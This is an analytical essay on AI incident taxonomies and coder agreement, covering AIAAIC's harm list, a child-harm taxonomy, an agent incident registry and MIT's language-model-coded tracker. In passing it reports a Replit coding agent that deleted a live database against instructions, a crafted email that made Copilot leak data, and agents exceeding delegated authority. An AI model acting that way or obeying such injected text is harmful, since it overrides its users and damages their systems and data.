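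Recording the date is enough to reproduce an old result, but comparing it with a new one requires a copy of the data from each date. The database offers weekly snapshots for download, according to the AI Incident Database's *The First Taxonomy of AI Incidents*, so anyone who keeps those files still has the old tags. With a published list of merges, showing the date, both names and the number of incidents affected, researchers could correct a trend without comparing whole snapshots. The list could also record when each new tag became available.

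## The AIAAIC taxonomy: using coder disagreement to rewrite definitions

CSET had two annotators code each incident but never published how well they agreed. Volunteers working on the AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) repository used coder agreement in writing their definitions. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) notes that people, not software, choose the repository's cases.

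By 2024 the AIAAIC repository held more than 1,500 incidents and issues. *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues, 2024) explains that the old categories made the repository hard to manage and did not cover harms that generative AI was producing. From June 2023, more than 25 volunteers, including lawyers, journalists, sociologists and computer scientists, answered an open call to write new categories. They met at least every two weeks.

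The group first emailed about 50 users of the repository, including some group members, to ask what they needed from it. It then reviewed earlier taxonomies, including CSET's and the OECD's, and drew on human rights charters to draft definitions. Outside experts in fields such as law, economics and politics commented on the draft. Finally, the volunteers coded real incidents, compared their answers and revised the definitions from week to week.

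### Nine types and 69 specific harms

The taxonomy has two levels. Each of the 69 specific harms belongs to one of nine types and has its own short definition.

| Harm type | Specific harms | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 4 | Impersonation, loss of copyright |
| Physical | 4 | Bodily injury, property damage |
| Psychological | 11 | Addiction, trauma |
| Reputational | 2 | Defamation, loss of trust |
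| Financial and business | 7 | Loss of earnings, monopolisation |
| Human rights and civil liberties | 11 | Discrimination, privacy loss |
| Societal and cultural | 15 | Job losses, damage to public health |
| Political and economic | 7 | Electoral interference, economic instability |
| Environmental | 8 | Carbon emissions, electronic waste |

Coders can give an incident as many harms as they find, and they mark each one "actual" or "potential". A harm is actual if the sources explicitly state that it happened, and potential if they suggest it is reasonably likely. This improves on CSET's scheme, where annotators make a similar distinction only for tangible harm. But "potential" covers both a danger that has not yet hurt anyone and a harm that probably happened but that no source confirms. If a newspaper reports that pupils shared a fake nude image of a classmate but doesn't mention how she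 reacted, coders can only mark her trauma as potential.

Marking harms as actual or potential also matters for tracking trends. According to *Not My Voice!* (2024), AIAAIC's earlier scheme defined harms as actual impacts, so anyone comparing the two schemes should leave out the potential ones. A 2025 article from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute criticized the International AI Safety Report for describing AIAAIC's taxonomy of harms as one of hazards, which are future threats. The criticism is fair, but the mistake is understandable because coders can use the taxonomy to record harms that have not happened.

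Some categories overlap by design. "Personal health deterioration" is a physical harm to an individual, while "damage to public health" is a societal harm to a group. Abercrombie and colleagues treat them as separate concepts and expect the second to accompany the first when many people fall ill, but they don't say how many. If a chatbot's diet advice makes twelve people ill, one coder may tick only the first category and another may tick both, and either choice fits the definitions.

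Other overlaps look accidental. The definition of "over-reliance" lists addiction among its results, although "addiction" is a separate category. The political and economic type covers damage to government services, but the specific harm for failing public services is in the societal type. A coder who picks the type first could therefore record a different type from one who starts with the specific harms. "Sexualisation" means sexual interest in a technology, so it does not cover fake nude images, but many people who see only the label on a chart will assume it does.

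### Nine rounds of test coding

Between February and April 2024, the volunteers completed nine rounds of coding and produced over 1,000 annotations on 39 incidents. They chose some incidents at random and others because they were clearly different from one another. They built an open-source annotation tool that showed the definitions beside the menus and let coders leave comments. For each incident, the tool drew a flow chart of the coders' answers and calculated Krippendorff's alpha. The group used disagreements between coders to find definitions that needed rewriting.

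The flow chart was probably more useful than the score for rewriting definitions. An editor who sees an alpha of 0.4 knows only that something is wrong. If the chart shows that half the coders chose "livelihood loss" and half chose "job losses", the editor can see that those two definitions need a clearer boundary.

A thousand annotations on 39 incidents is about 26 per incident, but the number of coders per incident was probably much smaller. *AI Harmonics* (Vei, Giudici and colleagues, 2025) reused 816 annotations from March and April 2024. Each one names a single harm and the group of people it affected, so a coder who found several harms in one incident produced several annotations. Some of the incidents may have had only one coder.

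Confusing annotations with incidents can distort the results. Vei and colleagues report 40 incidents in which AI harmed the human rights of vulnerable groups, but the nine rounds covered only 39 incidents in total, so the figure must be a count of annotations. An incident with six coders can therefore count six times as much as an incident with one, and a harm on which the coders disagreed still adds to the total. A team that publishes counts from a test like this first needs to settle on one set of codes per incident.

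Abercrombie and colleagues do not publish any of the alpha values, so readers can't tell whether agreement was good by April, or whether it improved at all. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does publish its alpha values. It is a study of harm to children that takes about a tenth of its incidents from AIAAIC.

It is also unclear how the tool calculated alpha for a single incident. With one record and one code per coder, observed and expected disagreement are equal, so alpha is 0 if any coders disagree and undefined if they all agree. The tool presumably split each incident into smaller questions, such as whether a particular harm was present.

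In that case the score depends on the length of the list. Suppose two coders each tick three harms, two of them shared, and the four harms ticked between them belong to four different types. Alpha is 0.65 if coders answer yes or no for each of 69 harms, but 0.53 if they do so for each of nine types. The longer list scores higher because it contains more harms that neither coder ticked. An edition with extra categories could therefore score higher even if coders agreed no better about the harms they found.

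The sample was small for so many categories. The nine rounds covered 39 incidents, or about four per round, so average alpha could rise simply because one week's cases were easier. Many of the 69 definitions may have had little or no testing. The data that Vei and colleagues used contain no environmental harms, which is unsurprising because carbon emissions and electronic waste build up over years and seldom cause a single newsworthy event.

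### What happens when alpha becomes the target

Abercrombie and colleagues treat average alpha as a performance indicator for the group and expect it to move towards 1 as the taxonomy improves. They say it will probably never reach 1, because volunteers vary and new uses of AI keep appearing. A numerical target forces a group to look at its disagreements, but the group can also raise alpha in ways that make the taxonomy less useful, most easily by merging difficult categories.

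In the following invented example, two coders each give 100 incidents one code. They often confuse addiction with over-reliance.

| Invented example, 100 incidents | Separate categories | Merged category |
|---|---|---|
| Both choose addiction | 10 | 36 in all |
| Both choose over-reliance | 10 | (included above) |
| One chooses addiction, the other over-reliance | 16 | (included above) |
| Both choose some other harm | 56 | 56 |
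| Only one chooses some other harm | 8 | 8 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.57 | 0.83 |

Merging the two categories raises alpha from below the lower conventional threshold to above the upper one, even though neither coder has changed any judgements. The merged category also combines people who can't stop using a chatbot with people who trust its answers too much, and these problems need different remedies.

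The published taxonomy doesn't seem to be the result of such merging. It still has 11 psychological harms, several of them hard to tell apart, and the group wanted a comprehensive list, which gave it a reason to keep harms separate. Merging is a greater risk in later editions, when the easy improvements in wording have been made and alpha is still below the target.

As a safeguard, an AIAAIC editor could check what each merger would lose before making it, and publish the result with the new alpha. *In Quest of an Extensible Multi-Level Harm Taxonomy for Adversarial AI* (2026), which presents a list of 66 harms mapped to AIAAIC's incidents, describes a suitable test. For each category, the list's developers asked whether removing it would leave coders unable to express some morally important harm.

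### Testing by the people who wrote the definitions

The volunteers who wrote the definitions also coded the test incidents. After weeks of discussing what "dignity loss" should include, they could agree on a case because they remembered the discussion, even if the written definition was still vague. New coders with only the codebook might agree much less often. Abercrombie and colleagues acknowledge that nobody outside the working group had tested the taxonomy.

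A small pilot of another taxonomy suggests that differences in coders' backgrounds can lead them to disagree. In *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (2024), three developers of a taxonomy of AI security incidents used it to code five cases. They disagreed most about the harm fields, where two of them had much less background than the third. If people who helped write a taxonomy can disagree for this reason, the journalists and members of the public AIAAIC hopes to serve probably will too.

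Outsiders have since used the AIAAIC list, mainly as a starting point. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, combined it with another taxonomy to code 499 incidents and ended up with 41 harms in 12 categories. AIAAIC treats privacy loss as one specific harm, but they needed a whole category for privacy and security. They also added "overburdening ecosystems", a harm that neither list contained, after magazines closed their submission pages because AI-written stories had overwhelmed the editors.

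This is good evidence about gaps in the list, but weaker evidence about whether the definitions are clear, because the two coders discussed every disagreement until they reached consensus. They also recorded at most two harms per incident and assumed the worst case when the facts were uncertain, so their counts are not comparable with AIAAIC's.

A published outside test of agreement on the 69 definitions is hard to find, but other studies show how to run one. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) had two annotators independently assign one or more labels to each of 300 incident records, drawn from a set that included 1,218 from AIAAIC. Their average Jaccard index was 0.68. The labels describe how organisations responded to incidents, not what harm occurred, but the same design would work for harms. In *ECHO* (2025), crowdworkers and language models chose up to two harms for each short scenario,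 and the researchers kept the harms that at least half of these annotators had chosen. That is a reasonable way to settle on an answer, but it hides the disagreements that an editor would want to see.

### The case for flexibility

Abercrombie and colleagues argue that a taxonomy of harm from new technology has to be flexible, whereas stability suits taxonomies of plants and animals. They expect to add categories and change definitions and groupings as new harms appear. They think most changes will affect the specific harms, not the nine types.

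Events since 2024 support the need for new categories. In *Move Fast and Mend Things*, Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) used a language model to build a list of harms from 575,000 Reddit posts written between January 2025 and June 2026. One harm on the list is grief when an AI companion is discontinued. AIAAIC has no category for this, so coders would have to choose between trauma, depression and perhaps addiction. Rowe and colleagues also point out that taxonomies written by experts take a lot of consultation to update. Abercrombie and colleagues' first version took hundreds of hours of volunteer work, and they doubt that this is sustainable.

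But a flexible taxonomy makes trends harder to read, especially when coders can choose several harms for one incident. Suppose coders record 600 harms in 200 incidents, 150 of them psychological. A new edition then splits "addiction" into compulsive use and emotional dependence, and coders tick both in 40 incidents where they used to tick "addiction". The same incidents now have 640 harms, 190 of them psychological, so the psychological share has risen from 25 to about 30 per cent. Counting the incidents with at least one psychological harm would avoid this error, since that number stays the same.

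The test data already seem to contain a smaller break. Vei and colleagues list "emotional & psychological" and "psychological" as separate types, with severity scores of 0.70 and 0.73. The published taxonomy has only "psychological". Probably the group renamed the type during testing and nobody combined the old label with the new one. A permanent identifier for each type would have prevented this. Vei and colleagues chose AIAAIC's data partly because they considered its taxonomy stable, although its developers describe it as constantly evolving.

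It is easier to revise a taxonomy and keep its data comparable than Abercrombie and colleagues suggest. WHO also has to add new diseases to its classification, but it announces when larger changes will come and keeps the identifiers of old concepts. The 66-harm taxonomy similarly uses numbered codes so that editors can add detail at the lowest level while changing the upper levels as little as possible. Rowe and colleagues kept their data comparable by finishing their list before classifying all 18 months of posts under it. Volunteers could reclassify a sample of old incidents by hand each time a definition changes, but they could hardly reclassify the whole repository.

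The taxonomy seems to have changed little since 2024. In *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance*, Golpayegani, Pandit and colleagues (2026), two of whom helped write the taxonomy, still describe nine types and 69 specific harms, while the repository has grown to more than 2,200 incidents. There is no sign of a later edition, but the version numbers are confusing. Abercrombie and colleagues call the list they published in 2024 the "first version", whereas Vei and colleagues refer to version 1.7 without explaining how the two differ. The group planned to invite the public to code both old and new incidents. If it does, it could give some newcomers only the written definitions, have them code the original 39 incidents, and publish their alpha beside the volunteers'.

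## Taxonomies for child harms and AI agents: adding categories for new failures

The AIAAIC volunteers expected that new kinds of harm would require changes to their list, mostly to the specific harms. In 2026, researchers studying incidents involving children and AI agents made such changes, and some measured how well coders could apply the resulting categories.

Jiao and colleagues published a taxonomy of harm to children in October 2026, along with codes for 1,331 incidents. They took 1,143 of the incidents from the OECD's monitor, which collects news reports automatically, and the rest from AIAAIC and the AI Incident Database.

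### Which general categories were too coarse

The team began with categories from taxonomies written mainly for adults and coded a trial batch of incidents to see what didn't fit. Most of the broad categories still worked, but the distinctions within them were too coarse. "Psychological harm" covered children who couldn't stop using an app, children who had seen something disturbing and children who had been manipulated by a chatbot. A category for hazardous content did not distinguish a child who saw sexual material from a child depicted in it.

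Jiao and colleagues added four main types of harm: sexualisation (sexual depictions of a minor), sexual exploitation (distributing or selling such depictions), addiction or compulsive use, and over-reliance or dependency.

Some of these names had appeared before. AIAAIC's list has addiction and over-reliance, and Li and colleagues used both, as well as sexualisation, in their study of 499 generative AI incidents. The bigger change is that Jiao and colleagues moved sexualisation from psychological harm, where it made up 46 of Li and colleagues' 69 cases, to "representation, dignity and social identity", because they think the harm lies in how others see the child depicted. Moving this one type back would reverse the order of Jiao and colleagues' two largest categories.

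| Harm to the individual child | As published | With sexualisation under psychological harm |
|---|---|---|
| Representation, dignity and social identity | 475 | 159 |
| Psychological | 409 | 725 |

Either grouping is defensible, but the two studies' psychological totals cover different things, so anyone comparing them will need the specific types to correct for the difference.

The codebook also has some problems that more testing could have caught. It gives Amazon's Alexa suggesting that a child touch an electrical outlet as an example of psychological harm, but an AI toy telling a child to touch electrical components as an example of physical harm. Two coders could each follow an example and put the same incident in different categories.

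Coders never used 38 of the codebook's types. "Anxiety / distress" has no incidents, while "emotional distress" has 36, so the first is probably redundant. "Dehumanization / objectification" is also empty, although sexualisation and sexual exploitation together account for 447 incidents. Coders could record only one harm per child, and presumably chose the more specific one. An empty category may therefore mean that a harm is rare, that another category duplicates it, or that it always occurs alongside a more striking harm.

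### Separate codes for the child and the population

Every incident gets one code for harm to an individual child or small group and another for harm to a wider population. In 2023, pupils at a school in Almendralejo, Spain, used an app to make fake nude images of classmates, which spread through messaging groups. The individual code for this incident is sexualisation, and the population code is toxic content because the images circulated among people who had nothing to do with making them.

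AIAAIC's coders have to decide for themselves whether an illness that affects several people also counts as damage to public health. Asking them a separate question about the population in every case should make that decision more consistent. It also keeps the count of harms to individuals from growing when coders start paying more attention to societal harm.

The coders recorded a population harm in 1,329 of the 1,331 incidents. Jiao and colleagues report that harm to a child is "frequently linked to population-level harm", but the link is almost automatic if nearly every incident receives both codes. In one case, a school's weapons detector mistook a bag of chips for a gun and police handcuffed a student. Coders recorded the population harm as erosion of due process, but one false alarm is weak evidence of that. To measure how often harm spreads beyond the child, coders need an option such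 as "no wider harm shown", and they need to use it.

Categories with similar names also cover different harms on the two lists. "Human rights and civil liberties" has 2 incidents on the individual list and 147 on the population list, largely because coders put a child's own loss of rights under "autonomy".

### A companion chatbot case

One of the study's worked examples is about a 14-year-old who died in 2024 after several months in a relationship with a chatbot persona on Character.AI.

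| Question | Code |
|---|---|
| Harm to the child | Physical and health: loss of life |
| Harm to the population | Physical, public safety: damage to public health |
| Main failure | Over-reliance or misleading human-like design |
| Contributing failures (noted but not counted) | No referral to crisis help; emotionally intimate design available to a minor |

The harm code records the outcome, and the failure code records how it came about, much as ICD-11 separates a harm from its cause and mode. This lets two coders agree about the death even if they disagree about the chatbot's part in it. It also means a later finding about the product's design would change the failure code but not the harm code.

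The disadvantage is that a search for psychological harm will miss the Character.AI case. Jiao and colleagues recorded over-reliance or misleading human-like design as the main failure in 146 incidents, but only 49 of those have a psychological harm code. Someone studying emotional dependence on chatbots therefore has to search both axes. The axes are also easy to confuse, because "over-reliance" is the name of a harm on one and part of the name of a failure on the other. The researchers seem to have confused them too, since elsewhere in the study they list the Character.AI case among their representative psychological cases.

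Recording only the final outcome can also distort a trend. Suppose 50 children a year become severely distressed after using companion chatbots, and more of them are physically injured as a result in the second year than in the first. Coders would record the injured children under physical harm instead of psychological harm, so the chart would show psychological harm falling even though just as many children were distressed. Letting coders record both harms for the same child, with a separate severity rating for each, would prevent this.

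### What the coders disagreed about

Two members of the team coded the incidents independently, then settled their differences by discussion. They measured agreement on a random sample of 150 incidents, using their codes from before the discussion. Alpha was 0.73 for harm categories and 0.67 for failure modes (the ways a system or its use went wrong). Kappa was 0.58 for a flag that marks a plausible worst case.

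If the sample resembled the full collection, these alphas mean the coders chose the same harm category about 80 per cent of the time and the same failure mode about 73 per cent of the time. Jiao and colleagues sensibly treat every finding that depends on failure modes as provisional.

Coders agreed least on two distinctions. The first was between violating contextual norms, such as a chatbot discussing adult topics with 13-year-olds, and failing to comply with regulations. Many expectations about children's safety are also law, so a product can easily violate both, but coders had to choose the failure closest to the harm. The second was between improper and malicious use, which depends on what the user intended. Coders of self-harm injuries in hospital records also have difficulty determining intent.

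The boundary between norms and regulations matters most for the results. Contextual norm violation, the study's most common failure, has 398 incidents and noncompliance has 227, which together make up 47 per cent of the total. If coders had classified 86 of the norm violations as noncompliance, noncompliance would have been the larger of the two. Asking "Did it break a rule?" and "Did it violate reasonable expectations?" as separate questions would remove the need to choose between the categories.

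Coders used the worst-case flag when a report didn't show whether the harm had fully happened. Li and colleagues assumed the worst in such cases but had no field to mark the assumption. For example, when a chatbot persuaded its user to have a dog put down, they coded the incident as if the decision had been wrong. The flag is unreliable, with a kappa of 0.58, but it lets analysts see how much a total depends on guesses.

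Jiao and colleagues give agreement figures only for the broad harm categories, so nobody knows how consistently coders can apply the four specific types that were the main reason for writing a new taxonomy. Sexualisation is probably easy to recognise, but compulsive use looks much harder to distinguish from dependency.

### Realised harm and demonstrated capability

An AI agent that can delete files or send money may be dangerous before it has hurt anyone, and security researchers often publish demonstrations to show this. *The Agent Incident Registry*, dated September 2026, describes a catalogue of 487 events involving AI agents and separates demonstrations from actual damage.

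The registry's curator records a harm as realised only if a real party experienced a real consequence. In July 2025, a coding agent on the Replit platform deleted a company's live database despite repeated instructions not to make changes, and the curator recorded this as realised harm. A month earlier, researchers had shown that a crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data. The weakness was real, but no customer is known to have been harmed, so the curator recorded it as demonstrated.

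A separate field records how the event became public.

| How the event became public | Records | Realised harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack in the wild | 110 | 92 |
| Safety failure with no attacker | 92 | 87 |
| Weakness disclosed by a researcher or vendor | 199 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |

The second field predicts the first well, but both are needed because every row has exceptions. In one demonstration, researchers' code ran on the machines of 16 people who had not consented, which is a real consequence even if nobody meant any harm.

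Without these fields, a count of agent incidents would partly measure how much security researchers publish. If they published twice as many disclosures and demonstrations, with the same rate of harm, the catalogue would grow by 59 per cent but cases of realised harm would grow by only 3 per cent. One independent research site supplied 75 of the 336 records of a generative AI agent acting, and removing its records would raise the share with realised harm from 24 to 31 per cent.

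The same problem affects comparisons between kinds of agent. Among those 336 records, realised harm appears in 8 per cent of those about simple assistants and 54 per cent of those about fully autonomous systems. But 76 of the 83 records about assistants are disclosures or demonstrations, compared with 26 of 59 for fully autonomous systems, so the gap doesn't show that autonomy makes agents nearly seven times as harmful. Among safety failures alone, all 4 records for assistants and 13 of 16 for fully autonomous systems involved realised harm. These are too few records to establish a difference in either direction.

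### Who acted, and which records are debatable

The registry also records the AI's role. In 380 cases the agent acted, in 69 it was the target of an attack, and in 36 a person acted on its output, as when a lawyer files citations the AI invented. In the other 2, a researcher only got the system to respond. An engineer designing limits on what agents may do needs the cases in which the agent acted.

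Such judgements are often arguable, and the curator marked 113 of the 487 records as debatable. Of the 380 records in which the agent acted, 33 per cent involved realised harm. The analysis found that classifying the debatable records differently could lower this share to as little as 27 per cent or raise it to as much as 42 per cent.

I'd like to see more databases do this, because it turns a vague warning about uncertainty into a range that a reader can use.

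The range covers only the doubts the curator noticed, though. The curator did not flag records that seemed obvious, even if two independent coders would have disagreed about them, so the true range may be wider.

### Mapping records to an outside list

OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of common software security risks, publishes a top ten for AI agents. It includes goal hijacking, where an attacker's instructions redirect the agent, and the misuse of tools the agent has permission to use. The registry links its records to this list so security teams can search for cases under names they already know.

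All 451 records within the list's scope have at least one of the ten codes, and the average is 2.14 codes per record. The other 36 records, mostly failures of perception or planning in robots and vehicles, have the label "out of scope". This is better than a blank field, which could also mean that nobody had checked the record.

Keeping the outside list separate from the registry's own fields should make revisions easier. When OWASP changes its list, the curator can rewrite the mapping without changing each record's description of the event. Software could rerun part of the mapping, since written rules alone produced the codes for 175 records. Another 271 records keep at least one code that a person assigned earlier, and someone would have to check those again.

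The codes are less suitable for counting because they overlap, they describe causes rather than harms, and rules assign some of them based on the values of other fields. A code assigned this way always agrees with the field it came from, so their agreement is not evidence that either is right. The registry's documentation therefore rules out using the codes to estimate how common each risk is.

The registry has fields for some facts that matter for understanding an agent failure but that public reports rarely contain. The level of access an agent had to its tools is "unknown" in all 487 records. In 390 records, it is unclear from the sources whether any safeguard worked. The broad type of trigger is "other" in 113 records.

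### When to split a category

In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) classified what went wrong between AI agents and the people dealing with them. From 695 incidents in the AIAAIC repository and the AI Incident Database, they derived 12 failure modes, such as an agent going beyond what its user had delegated.

They split a category when its incidents differed in what the user could have done. For example, they separated "no timely intervention", where the user never had a chance to step in, from "intervention or handoff failure", where the attempt to step in failed. They merged categories that described the same breakdown from different positions, so one category covered both users who couldn't tell what an agent had access to and users whose agent had overstepped.

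This is a better reason for merging than a low alpha, because it depends on how readers will use the categories. A harm taxonomy could use a similar rule and keep two harms separate if their victims need different help.

Wang and colleagues used only two levels of autonomy, depending on whether the user was involved in each of the agent's contributions, because reports seldom support finer distinctions. When they coded 139 incidents independently with the finished codebook, their agreement (kappa) was 0.95 for autonomy and between 0.74 and 0.93 for the failure modes. The registry has four levels of autonomy but no measure of how well coders agree on them.

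To check whether the 12 modes were enough, the researchers reviewed 280 incidents that their search had not picked up. They found 23 that belonged in the study, and all 23 fitted an existing mode. Because 23 is a small sample, up to 12 per cent of the missed incidents could still need a new mode. The check also suggests that the search missed about 230 incidents in all, so counts from the 695 could be short by a quarter.

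### Comparing claims of agreement

Two other studies reported higher agreement than Jiao and colleagues. Bajaj (2026), in *Evaluation Blindness*, sorted failures of deployed AI systems into six classes and reported a kappa of 1.00. Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Compound AI System Reliability*, studied systems built from several connected components, such as a search tool and a language model, and reported a kappa of 0.84. The table lists both with the other studies, including the taxonomy of AI security incidents in *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready*.

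| Study | What coders assigned | Incidents compared | Coders | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jiao and colleagues | Harm categories and failure modes | 150 | Two team members, before discussion | Alpha 0.73 and 0.67 |
| Wang and colleagues | 12 failure modes | 139 | Team members, after finishing the codebook | Kappa 0.74 to 0.93 |
| Bajaj | Six failure classes | 20 | The author and one outsider, before discussion | Kappa 1.00 |
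| Paul and Nandy | 23 failure modes | 150 | Two researchers, after two rounds of reconciliation | Kappa 0.84 |
| *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* | Tags for a whole security report | 5 | Three of the developers | Mean Jaccard index 0.71 |
| Li and colleagues | Harms, failures and who was harmed | None | Two authors, who settled differences by discussion | No coefficient |
| *The Agent Incident Registry* | All fields | None | A curator, then a reviewer who saw the codes | No coefficient |

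The figures can't be ranked because they measure different things. The clearest case is Paul and Nandy's kappa of 0.84, which their two researchers reached after coding every incident separately, merging their codes into 23 failure modes, and reconciling their answers over two rounds. Paul and Nandy don't report a figure from before those rounds.

Discussion raises kappa by a predictable amount. If coders resolve a share r of their disagreements, and chance agreement stays the same, then:

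1 − κ_after = (1 − r)(1 − κ_before)

A final kappa of 0.84 could mean that the researchers started at 0.68 and resolved half of their disagreements, or that they started at 0.36 and resolved three quarters. A starting kappa of 0.68 suggests a usable codebook, while 0.36 suggests a poor one. Jiao and colleagues settled every difference through discussion, so they could have reported a perfect score if they had calculated agreement afterward.

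A kappa score calculated after researchers discuss their coding overstates the agreement a new coder would reach, because the new coder gets only the codebook, as with AIAAIC's definitions. Sometimes one researcher defers to the other, which raises kappa without making any definition clearer.

Reconciliation is still worth doing because it usually produces better final codes and shows which definitions need work. If the coders write the rules they agreed on into the codebook, some of the improvement will carry over to other people. To find out how much, the team has to test new coders with the revised codebook on incidents that nobody has discussed. Wang and colleagues did part of this by waiting until their codebook was stable before testing, but their coders had helped to write it.

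Bajaj tested the definitions with a suitable coder, a machine-learning engineer at Meta. The engineer received only the six definitions and descriptions of 20 incidents, with no examples or discussion, and chose the same class as Bajaj for every incident.

Twenty incidents is a small sample, however. Two coders who agree 83 per cent of the time in the long run will still agree on all 20 about once in 40 attempts, so the exact 95 per cent interval for raw agreement runs from about 0.83 to 1. Given the chance agreement of 0.21 that Bajaj reports, the lower end corresponds to a kappa of about 0.79, which is still good.

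The task was also easier than most. There were only six classes, and the sample covered five, because no real incident in the collection belonged to the sixth. The descriptions may have contained strong hints, since simple keyword rules matched Bajaj's own label in 49 of 50 cases, though Bajaj had developed the rules on those same cases. The engineer had also written a paper on AI failures, which Bajaj cites and discloses, and so wasn't a typical newcomer.

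The engineer noticed four ambiguous incidents, including two with false legal advice or citations. These could count as a model fault or a compliance failure. Both coders classified them by their consequences, though another expert might well have used the cause instead.

Bajaj's main finding is that 53 per cent of real incidents were "silent", meaning that no alarm went off. Only Bajaj coded the field behind this figure, and a kappa for a different axis does not measure that field's reliability.

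The security taxonomy has since become the basis for an industry reporting standard, but its test of agreement between coders covered only five incidents. The Jaccard index, which measures how much the coders' tags overlap, ranged from 0.65 to 0.78, which the developers call good agreement. Two coders who each assigned 12 tags and matched on 10 would score 0.71. But the score averages over the whole report, so agreement on easier fields can hide disagreement about harm.

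Li and colleagues could probably still report a useful agreement figure. After training together on a tenth of their data, the two coders worked independently on the rest and met periodically to settle differences. If they kept their original codes, they have about 450 incidents for calculating agreement before discussion, three times as many as Jiao and colleagues used. The registry would need new coding because its reviewer could see the curator's codes, and its documentation rightly does not present this review as a measure of agreement. Having someone recode 150 records without seeing the existing codes would provide one.

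## The MIT AI Incident Tracker: a language model as coder

CSET's annotators took two years to code fewer than 300 incidents from the AI Incident Database. The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses a language model for the same task and now covers 1,600 incidents, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*. Policymakers and journalists already use the results. TIME's report on the tracker cautioned that nobody had yet fully validated the approach.

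### Two model calls per incident

*Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes the original pipeline, which made two calls to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet for each incident. In the first call, the model read the reports, summarised the incident, listed the harms under the tracker's categories, and coded the type of risk and its cause. In the second, it rated the severity of each listed harm.

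The second call received only the structured list of harms, not the original reports. Mylius separated the steps because commentary in the reports had contributed to misclassifications. An angrily worded article about a minor failure could presumably raise the failure's rating.

However, the second call can't correct errors in the first. If the summary omits an injury or presents an alleged loss as established, the severity rating will be wrong even if the model applies the scale carefully.

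The pipeline also stored a short justification for every decision and a rating of how well the reports supported the analysis. A reviewer who disagrees with a code can therefore look up the reason given for it, which few human coding projects record. The justification helps reviewers find mistakes, but a model can write a plausible justification for a wrong code.

A model can also answer far more questions than volunteers would. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) analysed the tracker's data as of 10 June 2026. By then each incident had three severity ratings in each of ten categories, one each for direct harm, indirect harm and harm inferred from the reports. The 1,498 incidents had 44,940 ratings in total, which would take one person about 750 hours at a minute per rating.

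### From ten harm categories to 13

Mylius based the tracker's first ten categories on CSET's taxonomy. Four cover physical damage to people, property, infrastructure and the environment, and a fifth covers financial loss. The other five cover privacy, civil and human rights, democratic norms, unequal treatment, and toxic or malicious content. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Taxonomy* now lists three more: psychological harm, epistemic harm, and child sexual exploitation and abuse.

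The Initiative does not say when it added the new categories. The data of 10 June 2026 had ten categories, and a report it published on 30 June also described ten, so the new ones probably reached the public tracker in the second half of 2026. The tracker's incident browser still refers to ten.

| Date | Change to the harm scale | Older incidents recoded? |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | First public description: ten categories | First coding of the archive |
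| 23 June 2025 | Severity from 1 to 5 instead of 0 to 10; clearer definitions | Yes, all of them |
| Probably after June 2026 | 13 categories | Apparently all of them |

The last entry is based on a statement by the MIT AI Risk Initiative that its pipeline has classified every incident in the database on the 13-category scale. For the 2025 change, the AI Incident Tracker (2025) said explicitly that it had reclassified everything for consistency.

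Every incident gets a separate rating in every category, so a new category doesn't automatically take incidents from the old ones, as it would if coders could choose only one. But a model that used to rate sexual images of a child as severe under malicious content might still give them a lower rating there once a more specific category is available. Comparing the old and new codes for the same incidents would reveal any such shift, but the Initiative does not seem to have published a comparison.

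The severity levels run from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5). The Initiative doesn't claim that a 4 for privacy is as bad as a 4 for physical harm. The scale applies to single incidents, so it leaves out harms that build up over many events, such as job losses.

The lowest level, "negligible", also includes incidents with no reported harm of that type, so a reader can't tell a trivial financial loss from none. The data that Giudici and colleagues used also contain zeros, although the published scale starts at 1.

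This affects the results of Giudici and colleagues, who measure how unevenly a category's ratings are spread over the five levels and suggest that the categories with the highest scores may deserve closer examination. Environmental harm scores highest, at 0.4612, mainly because nearly every incident has the lowest rating for it, which usually means that nobody reported any. A category in which every incident had the same rating would score 0.4619. Giudici and colleagues warn that a high score doesn't mean greater severity, but a separate code for "no harm reported" would have made the problem obvious.

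### How closely the model agrees with people

Mylius's early spot checks suggested that about 20 per cent of incidents had a severity rating one or two points away from a human's. A few were much further off, sometimes because the reports were sparse or inconsistent. Mylius didn't say how many incidents the checks covered. The tracker apparently still used the scale from 0 to 10, where two points are a modest difference. On the present scale, two points separate negligible from the middle level, so the 20 per cent figure can't be applied to it.

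The Initiative now states that the pipeline agrees with expert consensus about as well as two independent experts agree with each other, and promises an article, which does not appear to have come out by early December 2026. The closest substitute is a pilot study in the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026).

Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research independently coded ten incidents, using the original reports and the same instructions as the model. The incidents included at least one from each of the tracker's seven risk domains. The reviewers then resolved their disagreements, and the team compared eight models' coding with the resulting consensus.

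Before discussion, the reviewers' weighted kappa for harm severity was only 0.31. Several models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.5, agreed with the consensus more closely than that. But exceeding 0.31 doesn't make the ratings dependable. It may mean only that the scale is hard for both people and models to apply. Kappa is probably also lower because most incidents do no serious harm in most of the ten categories.

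The comparison also favours the models. Suppose two reviewers each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 80 per cent of the time, with independent errors. They will agree 68 per cent of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). If their discussion always leads to the right answer, a model that is also right 80 per cent of the time will agree with the consensus 80 per cent of the time. It will appear to beat the human baseline by 12 points although it is no better than either reviewer. Comparing the model with each reviewer's original codes would be fairer.

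Ten incidents is also a very small sample. If a model matched the consensus on eight, the 95 per cent confidence interval for its true rate of agreement would run from 44 to 97 per cent. The severity figure is based on 100 ratings, but each incident supplied ten of them, so they hold less information than ratings of 100 separate incidents would. The Initiative accepts that differences of one or two incidents are noise.

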